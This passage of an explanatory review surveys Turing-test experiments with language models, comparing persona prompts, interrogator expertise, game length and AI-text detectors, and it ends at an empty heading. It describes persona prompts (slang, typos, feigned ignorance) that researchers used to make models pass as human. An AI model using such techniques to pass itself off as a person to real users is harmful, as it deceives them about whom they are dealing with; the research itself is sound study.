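This strategy was sensible, but it meant that one of the interrogators' best clues that they were talking to a machine was how much it knew. The best prompt of 2023 had exploited this by having GPT-4 admit ignorance.

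The students were harder to fool than the online workers, whichever machine they faced. They asked more questions about logic and maths, but they also did better with nearly every other kind of question, so their choice of topics can't fully explain this. Jones and Bergen think the students may have benefited from common ground, since a student can ask another student where to get lunch on campus. The students still judged GPT-4.5, not their fellow student, to be the human in 69% of games.

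### How a machine can beat a real person

A win rate of 73% means that interrogators chose the machine over the real human in nearly three games out of four. Jones and Bergen explain that interrogators cannot measure humanness directly, so they compare each witness with their own ideas of how people and AI behave. A machine that types "idk lol" may differ so much from an interrogator's idea of AI that the interrogator picks it over a person who answers politely in complete sentences.

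The human witnesses were not coached. Jones and Bergen suspect that the witnesses might have matched GPT-4.5 if they, too, had been told to play an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang. They also had no reward for being convincing, since students got their course credit for taking part.

If "indistinguishable" is taken literally, GPT-4.5's 73% win rate counts as a failure, because an interrogator who reversed every verdict about it would have been right 73% of the time. The two witnesses differed in ways that interrogators noticed but misread. Jones and Bergen reply that people also differ in how human they seem, so a machine can be better than average at seeming human, just as it can be better than average at writing poetry.

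People who only read a transcript can also mistake a machine for a human. In *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans*, Rathi, Taylor and colleagues (2024) gave transcripts of earlier Turing tests to people and to language models. Both groups judged GPT-4 to be more human than the actual humans.

Software could detect differences that interrogators missed. In *Inverse Turing Bench*, Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026) tested whether various AI systems could identify which conversation in a pair had a human witness, using 557 pairs from the five-minute games. The original interrogators had been right on 55% of these pairs. GPTZero, a commercial AI-text detector, was right on 89% when it saw only the witnesses' messages, and the language model Claude Opus 4.6 was right on 78%.

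| Judge | Machine without persona | Machine with persona |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human interrogators | 69% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 96% | 59% |

The persona thus misled Claude as well as people, though Claude still performed above chance. It made little difference to GPTZero, which detects statistical patterns typical of language models and does not assess whether a character is believable. GPTZero scored only 59% against ELIZA because ELIZA's text lacks those patterns, while Claude identified ELIZA every time. Hager and colleagues caution that the best AI judges were released after the models they judged, and that developers may have trained them on those models' output.

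GPTZero, a detector of AI-generated text, would be very good at identifying the machine in a Turing test, but it would reject intelligent and unintelligent machines alike if they wrote like language models. The rules of the Kurzweil–Kapor wager would probably bar judges from using such a tool, but would not bar a human judge who had learned to recognize the same patterns.

Jones and Bergen conclude that the test is best understood as a measure of humanlikeness. In 1950, interrogators would have identified a machine mainly by its lack of intelligence. Computers are now so good at chess and arithmetic that interrogators look for personality and humour instead, and intelligence is no longer enough for a machine to seem human.

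Jones and Bergen argue that the models could not have won by superficial tricks alone, because a machine in a three-party game has to appear more human than at least half of the people it competes against. ELIZA's results partly support this, since its tricks were not enough. But bored human witnesses are easier to beat, and when interrogators judge mostly by style, a good imitation of a bored student's style may help a machine considerably.

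### The Finnish games

All the experiments so far took place mainly in English. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) expected a language model to do worse in Finnish, because developers have much less Finnish text to train on and everyday spoken Finnish differs a good deal from the written standard. Finns are also heavy users of AI, so they might recognise its style. In earlier imitation games between people, even second-generation Finnish Somalis had found it difficult to pass as majority Finns.

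The 36 participants played online in May 2026. A judge wrote a question, and the website sent it to another participant and to GPT-5.2. The judge saw both answers at the same time, so response speed could not reveal which was the machine's. After each pair of answers, the judge chose which respondent seemed human, rated their confidence and gave a reason. Judges had to do this at least three times before giving a final verdict, with no limit on time or questions.

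The researchers described the experiment to the model and asked it for a prompt that would make a language model convincing. The resulting persona was a Finnish student or worker aged 18 to 35 who types quickly on a phone, hesitates, forgets details, is sometimes inconsistent and does not try to seem intelligent or helpful. The researchers added one instruction, to make each answer about as long as the human's.

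So GPT-5.2 could work out what would seem human, at least when asked. This partly answers Bergen's doubt about the earlier models. The information about length may have helped it, but Segersven and Henttonen say they do not know by how much.

Their prediction failed. Of the 36 final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided, meaning the judge chose the lowest level of confidence. The 178 verdicts on individual questions were similarly split, with 66 right, 70 wrong and 42 undecided. With so few games, moderately skilled judges could have produced the same result by bad luck. The experiment also did not include ELIZA as a check on whether the judges were trying.

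The judges' reasons suggest that colloquial Finnish misled them. Sixteen judges cited it, on 23 occasions in total, and always as a sign of a human. They were right twice, wrong 15 times and undecided 6 times. One judge asked what the witnesses would tell their ten-year-old selves, and picked the answer with a missing comma and a colloquial word roughly equivalent to "gonna". The machine had written that answer, while the human had recommended exercise and Bitcoin in more standard Finnish.

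If the judges had been guessing, they would have scored 2 or fewer out of the 17 decided cases about once in 850 attempts. The true odds are somewhat less extreme because some judges appear more than once, but carelessness is still a poor explanation. The judges had an outdated theory about what machines cannot do.

In imitation games between people, language has been the most reliable way to identify an outsider, because outsiders rarely master the local way of speaking. The Finnish judges applied the same test to a machine that had no trouble speaking like a local. They did better when they relied on what they knew about the limits of language models, but they used this approach on only 24 questions. Signs of a personal history or taste also helped slightly.

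The games lasted between 30 and 100 minutes, but they are weaker evidence about longer tests than their length suggests. The judges asked only about five questions each, barely more than interrogators in the American games asked in five minutes, and none asked more than thirteen. Each Finnish participant was a judge and a witness at the same time, so much of the time probably went on answering somebody else's questions and waiting for replies.

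### How far the results extend

Tripling the length of an ordinary conversation did not enable lay interrogators to identify the machine, so a lack of time to ask a few sensible questions in five minutes cannot be the only reason the models passed. Hager and colleagues also found no steady relationship between transcript length and accuracy, for people or for the AI judges, although they had few very long conversations to examine.

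Lay interrogators may not want more time. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot of a related game in which interrogators had twenty minutes but consistently decided within ten.

Fifteen minutes is much shorter than two hours, and the existing data fit very different predictions for the longer test. Among online workers, LLaMA's win rate fell from 65% after about four questions to 56% after about eleven. If that drop was entirely real and each further question is equally likely to expose the machine, the chance of exposure is about 2% per question, and the win rate would fall to about 10% after two hours at the same pace. If the drop was only random variation, the win rate would still be about 60% after two hours. Finding out which prediction is closer would require running the longer test, and the result might be different for a newer model.

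Interrogators' motivation is another weakness of these experiments. Jones and Bergen suggest paying interrogators for correct verdicts, giving them practice with feedback, and recruiting experts in AI or psychology. In their studies, people who said they knew more about language models were not consistently more accurate, but self-ratings are a poor measure of expertise.

Wellyanto and colleagues' game is stricter in a different way, because the machine must pass for a particular person whom the interrogator knows. They built a system from ten years of one researcher's messages and tested it on 20 friends and colleagues. Interrogators preferred the system to a friend imitating the researcher in 7 of 10 rounds, and preferred the real researcher to the system in 13 of 20. Neither result is clearly different from chance. The rules kept conversation to a set topic, such as rescuing a baby elephant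 from a skyscraper, because a question like "What did I give you for your birthday?" would have ended the game at once.

The passes are also limited to text conversations. *Human or Machine?* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports 2,968 judgements of spoken conversations involving nine speech systems, none of which passed. The Metaculus question on general AI allows audio files, so a machine that did well in the American games might fail that test because of its voice.

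The largest omission in these experiments, as tests of general intelligence, is hard tasks. Only about 120 of the 1,023 five-minute games included any question about knowledge or reasoning, and a witness could always decline to answer. None of the experiments required witnesses to solve a difficult problem, so nobody knows how the machines would have compared with a person who could solve one.

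## Experiments in which the machine was identified, and why results differ

The machine passed in some recent experiments, but in three others interrogators usually identified it. In the most careful of the three, they made one mistake in 37 games.

### Turing's game without a time limit

Temtsin and colleagues tried to follow Turing's 1950 instructions as literally as possible. They ran two kinds of game at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand. In one, GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, played against a human. In the other, a man pretending to be a woman played against a real woman, which set Turing's pass mark. They recruited 210 people, who each played once, for 84 games. They excluded eight games because players misunderstood their roles and two because OpenAI's servers failed, which left 37 games of each kind.

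Turing wanted interrogators who were not experts on machines, so the researchers kept people from computer science and philosophy out of the games against the computer. After practising on a dummy chatbot, the interrogator sat alone in a room with two laptops, one for each witness. There was no time limit. The interrogator gave a verdict by putting sticky notes marked "COMPUTER" and "HUMAN" on the laptops.

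Interrogators correctly identified GPT-4-Turbo in 36 of 37 games, or 97%. In the man-and-woman games, they were right in 16 of 37, or 43%. One sentence in the paper swaps the two figures, but the abstract and the confidence intervals confirm the figures given here.

On Copeland's reading of Turing, the machine had to mislead interrogators as often as the men did. The men misled them in 21 of 37 games (57%). GPT-4-Turbo did so once, so it would have failed under any of the usual pass marks. The choice of pass mark would matter more for a better machine. The 95% confidence interval for the men's success rate runs from 41% to 72%, which is too wide to determine whether a machine that won 55% of its games had matched them. Temtsin and colleagues found no significant difference between the men's result and chance. They accept that some researchers will prefer a 50% pass mark because a second set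 of games takes considerable effort, but they still recommend including the human game.

The games against the machine lasted 14 minutes on average, and the man-and-woman games lasted 24. Only four games ended within five minutes, and the verdict was correct in all four. In their abstract, Temtsin and colleagues suggest that shorter time limits may explain why machines passed in earlier studies. Their data give this little support, because the length of a game did not predict whether the verdict was right (p = 0.17).

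However, that analysis can't rule out a benefit from extra time. Interrogators made only one mistake about the machine, so accuracy barely varied in those games, and an effect of duration would have been hard to detect. Interrogators also chose when to stop. If people who spotted the machine quickly stopped early and people who were unsure carried on, the longer games would have contained the harder decisions, which could hide a real benefit from extra time.

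### A harder test of a very small model

Rahimov and colleagues ran an easy test and a harder one with the same model. They recruited American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. In the easy test, a worker chatted with one witness for two minutes and then said whether it was a human or an AI. In the harder test, the interrogator had five minutes with a human and a machine side by side. The harder test also included the attention quiz and the 50-cent bonus for a correct verdict.

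Rahimov and colleagues tested Llama 3.2 1B with and without a persona prompt that called for typos, hesitation, slang and personal anecdotes. The model has about a billion parameters, the numbers that a language model learns in training. The LLaMA model that passed in Jones and Bergen's games has about 400 times as many.

| Instructions | Right in the single chat | Right in the double chat | Chi-squared | p |
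| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No persona | 28 of 41 (68%) | 27 of 29 (93%) | 6.21 | 0.013 |
| Persona | 18 of 41 (44%) | 22 of 31 (71%) | 5.24 | 0.022 |

The chi-squared statistic measures how far the counts are from those expected if the format made no difference. It equals *n*(*ad* − *bc*)² / [(*a* + *b*)(*c* + *d*)(*a* + *c*)(*b* + *d*)], where *a* and *b* are the numbers of right and wrong verdicts in one format, *c* and *d* are the same numbers for the other, and *n* is the total. For the games without a persona, this is 70 × (28 × 2 − 13 × 27)² / (41 × 29 × 55 × 15), or 6.21.

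The values in the table differ from the published ones. Rahimov and colleagues give 4.97 for the games without a persona and 6.21 for the games with one, but 6.21 is the value for the games without a persona, and 4.97 matches neither set of counts. Yates's correction, a common adjustment for small samples, lowers the correct values to 4.82 and 4.20 (p = 0.028 and 0.040). Both differences are significant at the usual 5% level with or without the correction, and the mistake does not affect the paper's main conclusion.

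It is much harder to say why accuracy rose, because the researchers changed the number of witnesses, the length of the test, the pay and the screening all at once. Extra time was probably not the main reason, since five minutes split between two witnesses is only two and a half minutes each.

The accuracy figures for the two formats also measure different things. The single chat was always with a machine, so its accuracy is the share of workers who answered "AI", and a worker who suspected everyone would have scored 100%. General suspicion does not help in the double chat, because the interrogator has to choose between two witnesses.

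An equally perceptive interrogator should also do better when comparing two witnesses than when judging one. Let *d* be how different humans and machines seem to the interrogator, relative to the variation within each group. In the standard statistical model, an unbiased interrogator is right with probability Φ(*d*/2) about a single witness and Φ(*d*/√2) about a pair, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Someone who is right 68% of the time about one witness should therefore be right about 75% of the time when comparing two. If the workers were unbiased, the comparison alone would account for about seven of the 25 points gained without a persona. The real figure could be quite different, because nobody knows how often these workers would have called a human an AI.

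Rahimov and colleagues conclude that more demanding tests reveal "deeper limitations" in AI. Their harder test did make the machine easier to identify, but interrogators seem mostly not to have tested whether it could do anything difficult. In the double chats with a persona, the most common topic was the weather, followed by whether the witness was a bot and what it had been doing that day. Interrogators did better on less ordinary topics such as humour, logic and human experience, but only a handful of conversations covered those.

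The bonus may have encouraged people to try harder. Conversations in this study had 14 messages, compared with a median of eight in Jones and Bergen's games, which had the same five-minute limit.

### Ten games with ChatGPT-4

Restrepo Echavarría published a much smaller experiment in 2025. Interrogators questioned ChatGPT-4 and a human over WhatsApp for about seven minutes, and identified the machine in nine of ten games. Guessing is an unlikely explanation, since the probability of guessing right in nine or more games is 11/1,024, or 1.07%. But with so few games, the interrogators' true accuracy could be anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%.

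Temtsin and colleagues complain that the study does not specify whether the interrogators questioned the two witnesses simultaneously or in turn. In a critique that reuses the original title, *ChatGPT-4 in the Turing Test*, Giunti (2025) disputes the conclusion that ChatGPT-4 fails the test.

The interrogators said they could identify the machine because it answered more intelligently than the human. If they were right about their own reasons, a less capable machine might have done better. Their verdicts are good evidence that ChatGPT-4 did not resemble the human witnesses, but no evidence that it lacked intelligence.

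### Why the results conflict

The table compares these results with Jones and Bergen's and with the Finnish experiment by Segersven and Henttonen. In every game, the interrogator had to choose between a human and a machine.

| Machine | Instructions | Interrogators | Bonus for a correct verdict | Length | Correct verdicts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4-Turbo | Student who writes formally | New Zealand university, in a laboratory | No | No limit, 14 minutes on average | 36 of 37 (97%) |
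| Llama 3.2 1B | No persona | US online workers | Yes | Five minutes | 27 of 29 (93%) |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Casual persona | US online workers | Yes | Five minutes | 22 of 31 (71%) |
| ChatGPT-4 | One prompt throughout | Ten people on WhatsApp | No | About seven minutes | 9 of 10 (90%) |
| GPT-4o | No persona | US students and online workers | No | Up to five minutes | 98 of 125 (78%) |
| GPT-4.5 | No persona | US students and online workers | No | Up to five minutes | 91 of 141 (65%) |
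| GPT-4.5 | Young person who uses slang | US students and online workers | No | Up to five minutes | 69 of 254 (27%) |
| GPT-5 | Young person who uses slang | US online workers | No | Fifteen minutes | 61 of 150 (41%) |
| GPT-5.2 | Casual Finnish persona | Finnish volunteers | No | No limit, 30 to 100 minutes | 17 of 36 (47%) |

Researchers have clearly isolated the effect of only one of these factors, the prompt. Jones and Bergen randomly assigned interrogators to GPT-4.5 with or without a persona, and the persona reduced interrogators' accuracy from 65% to 27%. In Rahimov and colleagues' study, a persona reduced accuracy by 24 percentage points in the single chat and 22 in the double chat.

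In *Judging the Judges*, Rathi, Bergen and Jones found a similar effect when they varied GPT-4o's prompt. Fifty students read transcripts of two-party games. They judged the model human 84% of the time when the prompt called for informal writing and spelling mistakes, 64% when it called for sarcasm and moodiness, and 30% when it only told the model to persuade the interrogator that it was human. They judged real people human 73% of the time.

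GPT-4-Turbo's prompt in the New Zealand games instructed it to act as a student at the university, answer "in formal language for up to two sentences", make frequent grammatical errors and seldom end a reply with a question. Few students chat like that, and readers in Rathi and colleagues' study cited excessive formality and perfect grammar among their reasons for judging a witness to be an AI. The formal style may well have given GPT-4-Turbo away, but nobody appears to have tested this by repeating the games with a different prompt.

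GPT-4-Turbo was also instructed to wait before answering, as if it were thinking and typing. A language model cannot delay its own messages, so unless the software added a pause, interrogators could have noticed how quickly the replies arrived. Jones and Bergen's software delayed each message according to its length.

Temtsin and colleagues are more worried about persona prompts that help the machine. They compare the sassy, ignorant character in Jones and Bergen's earlier games with Eugene Goostman's pose as a foreign child. This is a fair objection to treating a pass as evidence of intelligence, but it doesn't help to show that a model can't pass. A model that fails with one prompt may still pass with another, and one convincing pass is enough to show that it can.

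The two groups also put very different amounts of work into finding a good prompt. Jones and Bergen tried seven language models and five prompts in an exploratory study, then used the best combinations. Temtsin and colleagues asked candidate chatbots whether they were bots and whether they were men or women, then held a trial conversation of ten questions and answers. They chose GPT-4-Turbo over GPT-4 because it was cheaper.

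If the New Zealand prompt was weak, the two groups' results are much less contradictory than they look. The closest comparison in Jones and Bergen's data is the students who questioned GPT-4o without a persona, who were right in 45 of 54 games (83%). That is below the 97% in New Zealand, but both samples are small, and the gap is far smaller than the difference a persona can make.

Differences in game length explain little of the disagreement. Interrogators were right 97% of the time in the New Zealand games, which lasted an average of 14 minutes, but only 41% of the time against GPT-5 in Jones and Bergen's 15-minute games. The Finnish judges had no time limit and did no better than chance. A five-minute limit therefore cannot be the main reason machines passed, though two hours of determined questioning might still make a difference.

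The choice of model also matters, though its effect is harder to separate from the other factors. With the same persona prompt and the same kinds of interrogators, GPT-4.5 did clearly better than the large LLaMA model. The tiny Llama model won only 29% of its double chats with a persona, but it had a different prompt and its opponents could earn a bonus. A newer model doesn't automatically do better. Without a persona, GPT-4.5's win rate was not significantly higher than ELIZA's among either the students or the online workers.

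GPT-4, a close relative of GPT-4-Turbo, fooled people in just over half of its games in Jones and Bergen's easier two-party test of 2024, so the New Zealand result also doesn't show that models of GPT-4's generation couldn't fool people.

The machines also had different amounts of local information. Jones and Bergen gave theirs recent news and, for the games with students, the current psychology courses. GPT-4-Turbo's prompt named the university and the city but gave no details about either, so an interrogator in New Zealand could ask about a lecture or that morning's weather, and only the human witness would be sure to know. This would be a weakness in how the researchers prepared the machine, not in its ability to reason, and would be easy to fix.

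No one has isolated the effect of incentives. The most accurate interrogators were offered no bonus, so money is clearly not essential for high accuracy, though people in a laboratory may concentrate more than people at home. Rahimov and colleagues criticise Jones and Bergen for using neither a bonus nor a quiz. They also suspect that playing several rounds, in different roles, as interrogator or witness, confused people, and they point out that accuracy fell in later rounds. Jones and Bergen found a significant effect of the number of completed games among the online workers but not among the students. Fatigue or confusion may have lowered accuracy overall, but it is a poor explanation for the effect of the persona, because the same interrogators met machines with and without one, in random order.

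### The missing rerun with a 2026 model

Temtsin and colleagues revised their paper in August 2026, but they had run the experiment by May 2025, when Rahimov and colleagues cited its result. Newer models have long since overtaken GPT-4-Turbo, ChatGPT-4 and Llama 3.2 1B. Temtsin and colleagues suggest that their finding may apply to other language models because progress has become incremental, and that repeating the experiment may not be worthwhile for several more generations. This is hard to accept now that GPT-5 has passed a fifteen-minute test and GPT-5.2 has passed one without a time limit.

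No one appears to have repeated the New Zealand protocol with a model released in 2026. The Finnish experiment comes closest, because it had two witnesses, no time limit and a fairly recent model, but it had no man-and-woman game or other all-human game to set the pass mark.

Other experiments from 2026 depart further from Turing's game. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!*, Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues (2026) put 17 people and 19 language models into group chats of four. After three minutes, every participant, including the models, had to say which of the others were human. People still sometimes mistook models for humans. But this was not a strict test, because four participants sharing three minutes had little chance to question one another. Participants also didn't know how many humans were in their chat, which made the task harder.

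Wellyanto and colleagues used interrogators who knew the person the machine was imitating. Their game also differed from Turing's, because rounds lasted at most ten minutes and kept to a set topic.

A rerun could keep the New Zealand laboratory and the unlimited time but vary the prompt and the model separately. GPT-4-Turbo, if still available, and a current model would each play some games with the original formal prompt and others with an informal prompt that included local news. If GPT-4-Turbo did much better with the informal prompt, the original prompt would largely explain its failure. If only the current model did well, whichever prompt it had, the improvement in models would better explain the different results. The organisers would also need to repeat the man-and-woman games with people from the same university, because a pass mark from one group may not suit another. Temtsin and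 colleagues advise allowing about 44 minutes per game, which would have been enough for 97% of theirs.

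## Do expert interrogators do better?

Most of the interrogators in these experiments were students or paid volunteers who spent their time on small talk. Many proposals for strict tests would replace them with experts, who could specialize either in a subject or in language models. A chemist can tell whether an answer about chemistry is right. Someone who uses language models every day knows how they write and where they fail, and may be able to identify one without knowing any chemistry. Barnett's long, informed test requires experts in language models, while an older proposal relies on subject experts.

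### Feigenbaum's specialists

In *Some Challenges and Grand Challenges for Computational Intelligence* (2003), the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum proposed an imitation game for specialists. One player is an elite practitioner of a natural science, engineering or medicine, such as a member of the US National Academy of Sciences, and the other is a computer. A judge from the same discipline sets problems and asks for explanations and theories, as one might with a colleague, then says which player is human. Feigenbaum would hold the contest in three disciplines, and the computer would pass if the judge in any one of them could not reliably tell the players apart.

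These rules make it much harder to pass by feigning ignorance. Turing's witness could decline to write a sonnet, but an astrophysicist who declines every hard question about stars looks suspicious. The judge also knows enough to notice a fluent wrong answer.

The challenge is, however, a narrow test for AGI. A machine can pass by winning in astrophysics alone, even if it cannot answer legal questions or plan a budget. Elite disciplines are also small, so a judge might recognise a colleague's opinions from years of conferences and identify the machine by elimination.

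### Outsiders who pass as insiders

Sociologists have played a similar game without machines for two decades. A member of some group questions a fellow member and an outsider posing as one, then tries to tell them apart. Collins and Evans (2015) write in *Expertise Revisited I* that they began their own experiments in 2004, with colour blindness and perfect pitch. They wanted to study "interactional expertise", the ability to talk like a specialist without being able to do the specialist's work.

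Collins had acquired this ability himself. He began a long study of gravitational-wave physicists in the mid-1990s, and by 2000 he could argue with Barry Barish, the director of the LIGO detector project. They disagreed about whether physicists understood the noise in a 40-metre prototype well enough to build detectors four kilometres long. *Nature* reported in 2006 that Collins had since passed as a physicist in a written test. He and a real specialist answered the same seven questions. Of the nine specialists who compared their answers, seven could not decide and two picked Collins as the real specialist.

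Researchers usually score these games with an identification ratio, which Segersven and Henttonen used in Finland. The ratio is the number of right verdicts minus the number of wrong ones, divided by the total number of verdicts, including undecided ones. A score of 1 means the judges were always right, and guessing gives about 0. Collins's nine judges scored −2/9, or about −0.22.

Collins and Evans proposed that someone who has learned only a group's language can, in principle, become indistinguishable from a practitioner "in any test involving language alone". They did not really believe this, and in 2007 they tested blind people to find the point at which it failed. They were surprised not to find such a point. They now think the hypothesis needs some modification because certain conditions present from birth affect early brain development.

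If the hypothesis is roughly right, even an excellent specialist judge may be unable to tell someone who can do the work from someone who can only talk about it. Collins could debate noise in a detector without being qualified to reduce it. Such talk is still evidence of considerable ability. Collins and Evans argue that an outsider's understanding can be as good as a practitioner's for making technical judgements, which might be enough for much advisory work. But they also argue that nobody can learn a practice from conversation alone.

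Feigenbaum's judge can partly overcome this by setting problems. That approach works best in fields such as mathematics, where much of the job is solving problems in writing, and much less well in surgery.

### Climbers and programmers

In *Can a machine talk the talk though not climb the rock?*, Segersven and Arminen (2025) ran a pilot of the sociologists' game with rock climbers and ChatGPT-4. The climbers could ask anything they thought would distinguish the machine from a fellow climber. ChatGPT passed in several areas of climbing talk but failed on experience, especially bodily experience. According to Segersven and Henttonen, it was fluent in slang and facts but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training.

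This looks inconsistent with the three-party study, in which asking about human experiences was among the least effective strategies. The climbers may have asked better questions. Training data contains many descriptions of the wind on people's faces, but probably far fewer of losing one's nerve halfway up a particular kind of wall, and a climber knows what a believable answer sounds like. But the climbers also faced an older model, and questions about experience worked fairly well for lay interrogators in the games of 2023 and 2024. Repeating the climbers' test with a current model would help to separate the two explanations.

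The climbing result also counts slightly against Collins and Evans's hypothesis. They note that it is hard to test, partly because researchers must show that anyone who passes learned only from language. A language model comes unusually close to meeting that condition, yet it failed among climbers. Collins and Evans could reply that the model had learned mostly from written text and had never spent years talking with climbers.

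Segersven has since adapted the game for other groups. *Introducing the Competence Imitation Game*, by Segersven and Mannila, describes a round in which a professional programmer asked the respondents what they did when they got stuck on a programming task. The model gave a tidy list that included checking the error messages, breaking the problem into parts and asking colleagues. The human said it depended on the problem, and that the last resort was a colleague who probably knew the topic.

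The judge chose correctly, for two reasons. The human's answer recognised that problems differ, and the model's commas made its answer look like a list. Only the first draws on programming experience, since anyone who had used a chatbot might have thought of the second. Neither shows that the model would be worse at fixing a bug, which the judge could have tested by giving both respondents some broken code.

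Insider knowledge helps some groups more than others. Segersven and Henttonen argue that judges need shared standards of competence, which come from belonging to an active group with a common language. Even then, insiders can misjudge if their ideas about machines are outdated, as the Finnish judges did when they took colloquial speech as a sign of a human.

### Dennett's experts

In *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023), Eric Schwitzgebel, David Schwitzgebel and Anna Strasser tested whether specialists on Daniel Dennett could tell his answers from a language model's. They further trained GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, on Dennett's writings, then asked Dennett and the model the same ten philosophical questions. They collected four of the model's answers to each question without picking the best ones. Participants saw all five answers to a question and tried to choose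 Dennett's, so guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

The 25 experts on Dennett's work were right 51% of the time, although the researchers had expected at least 80%. The 302 readers of philosophy blogs were right 48% of the time, and ordinary online participants did little better than chance.

The experts' score is better than it sounds, because they had to pick the human answer out of five, and the other four were the model's. Under the standard statistical model for such choices, picking correctly from five answers 51% of the time is equivalent to picking correctly between one human answer and one machine answer about 77% of the time. For the blog readers, the equivalent is about 75%. Some background in philosophy apparently helped a good deal, but specialist knowledge of Dennett added very little.

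GPT-3 is a very old model, so these figures are not evidence of how experts would do today. But the figures show that specialists can mistake a weak system's prose for a leading philosopher's when they only read short answers. The experts could not ask GPT-3 to defend a claim or apply it to a new case, and it would probably have done much worse if they could.

### People who know language models

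Jones and Bergen asked their interrogators how much they knew about language models and how often they used chatbots. Neither answer consistently predicted accuracy in the five-minute games. In the fifteen-minute games, neither had a significant effect, nor did age, gender or education (all p > 0.14).

In the earlier 2023 games, by contrast, Jones and Bergen found that interrogators who knew more about language models were better at identifying GPT-4. Knowing the quirks of one generation of models may help less in identifying the next, although the two experiments differed in many other ways.

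The later result does not show that AI experts would do no better than anyone else, because probably few of the students and online workers were experts. The comparison was mostly between laypeople who knew a little and laypeople who knew somewhat more. People who test language models for a living might notice things that both groups missed.

Nobody appears to have run an imitation game with interrogators chosen for their expertise in AI. In their 2024 paper, Jones and Bergen describe the Loebner Prize's judges as experts, but the contest's entrants were far weaker than current language models.

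The nearest substitute is the group-chat experiment by Di Maio and colleagues, in which 13 of the 17 human participants had a background in computing. Those 13 scored 72.8%, compared with 72.1% for all 17. The other four participants are too few for a useful comparison, the chats lasted only three minutes, and the models were fairly small and freely available.

Even the 72% is hard to interpret. Di Maio and colleagues say they counted an answer as correct only if the judge named every human in the group and no machines, which would happen by chance one time in eight. But they also report that half of the participants whom judges labelled human were machines. If the 72% is instead the share of individual labels that were right, the judges would have scored just as well by calling everyone a machine, because changing their "human" labels to "machine" would have corrected as many labels as it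 made wrong.

### Reading an article and questioning a witness

There is much stronger evidence that familiarity with AI helps people recognise its prose. For *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors of AI-generated text* (2025), Jenna Russell, Marzena Karpinska and Mohit Iyyer hired people to label 300 non-fiction articles as human-written or AI-written. The majority vote of five frequent users was wrong about only one article. These readers had no special training, and they did well even when the researchers had paraphrased the AI articles or prompted the model to write more like a human. People who seldom used language models did little better than chance.

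If five readers were each right 93% of the time and made their mistakes independently, together they would make about one error in 300. A single reader acting as interrogator would therefore be less reliable than the headline result suggests, but still far better than the lay interrogators in most of the recent games.

Much of this advantage could disappear in the five-minute games. An article contains hundreds of words of continuous prose, enough for a model's habitual words and sentence patterns to show. In the games, a witness typically sent about four messages, each limited to 300 characters. A model told to type like an introverted 19-year-old also avoids much of the vocabulary that experienced readers look for.

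Rathi, Taylor and colleagues (2024) found that people and language models who only read transcripts did worse than chance overall and were less accurate than the original interrogators, who could choose their questions. But choosing questions is a different skill from recognising AI writing, and someone who recognises an AI's style immediately may still not know what to ask a witness that hides it.

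Knowing AI prose well would probably help interrogators more in longer tests. At 20 words a minute, a witness would type 2,400 words in two hours, more than many articles contain. With that much text, interrogators with this skill could do much better than they would in five minutes, even if they asked nothing difficult.

In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) give some idea of what frequent users notice. They used short stories about deception, irony and misunderstanding, each followed by a question about what a character was thinking or doing. People and GPT models wrote answers, and the researchers kept only those that earned full marks. More than 3,800 human judges then each saw one story with one human and one AI answer. Some had to identify the AI answer and others the human one. The researchers also gave this task to the models that had written the answers.

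The table shows how well each group told the answers apart. Guessing would give a score of 0, and a negative score means the judges were usually wrong.

| Judge | AI answers written by | Finding the AI answer | Finding the human answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | GPT-4 | 1.36 | 1.10 |
| People | GPT-5 | 0.77 | 0.27 |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 0.79 | −1.11 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 2.09 | 2.01 |

An unbiased judge with a score of 0.27 is right about 55% of the time, one with 0.77 about 65%, and one with 2 about 84%. The judges were probably somewhat more accurate than this, because Zhao and colleagues corrected for small samples in a way that pulls the scores towards zero.

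People did much worse against GPT-5 than against GPT-4. They still tended to treat a long answer as a sign of AI, which had been a good clue with GPT-4 but no longer worked. Frequent chatbot users had adjusted by paying attention to dense punctuation and the absence of typing errors, and were better at finding GPT-5's answers. They had no advantage when asked to find the human answer, or against GPT-4 in either task. This may explain why Jones and Bergen's surveys found no consistent effect, since their interrogators also had to say which witness was human.

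Zhao and colleagues also checked whether the answers contained enough clues to tell GPT-5 from a person. A simple statistical model using 12 features, including length, punctuation and spelling, separated GPT-5's answers from human ones with 92.5% accuracy, so people missed clues that were available to them. However, GPT-5 had no instruction to imitate a person, and a persona prompt could have removed some of those clues.

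### Friends as interrogators

Someone who knows the person being imitated has another kind of expertise. Wellyanto and colleagues first ran their personal imitation game without a machine, using ten groups of three people who knew one another well. One friend imitated another while the third tried to identify the real one, with money at stake for all three. The interrogators were right in 17 of 30 rounds, which is not clearly better than guessing.

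Closeness seemed to help both sides, because a close friend knows what to look for as an interrogator and what to imitate as an impostor. The interrogator in the closest group was wrong in all three rounds, while those in the next two closest groups were right every time.

The judges in the later rounds with a machine had known the imitated researcher for two to thirteen years, and they too did not do clearly better than chance. Those rounds were less strict than they might sound, because the judges did not know that a machine was playing, and the researcher had to answer two conversations at once when he competed against it, which may have made him less like himself. When asked afterwards whether any player might have been an AI, six of the 20 judges said they had suspected it.

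Several friends noticed faults that a stranger would have missed. The system used too many emojis and produced one of the researcher's catchphrases too early. When a friend called it incompetent, it did not push back as the real man would have. When the real researcher mentioned New Orleans, where he and one of the friends had been for a bachelor party, the system did not take up the reference.

A brilliant stranger posing as the researcher would make the same sort of mistakes, so failing this game is very weak evidence about general intelligence, although failures to follow the conversation might matter more widely. Wellyanto and colleagues also describe the *Individual Turing Test*, in which acquaintances ranked possible replies by how likely the imitated person was to have written them. Current methods failed when acquaintances were the judges but did far better with strangers, so using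 friends as judges can make it much harder to pass as a particular person without requiring any more ability.

### Machines as interrogators

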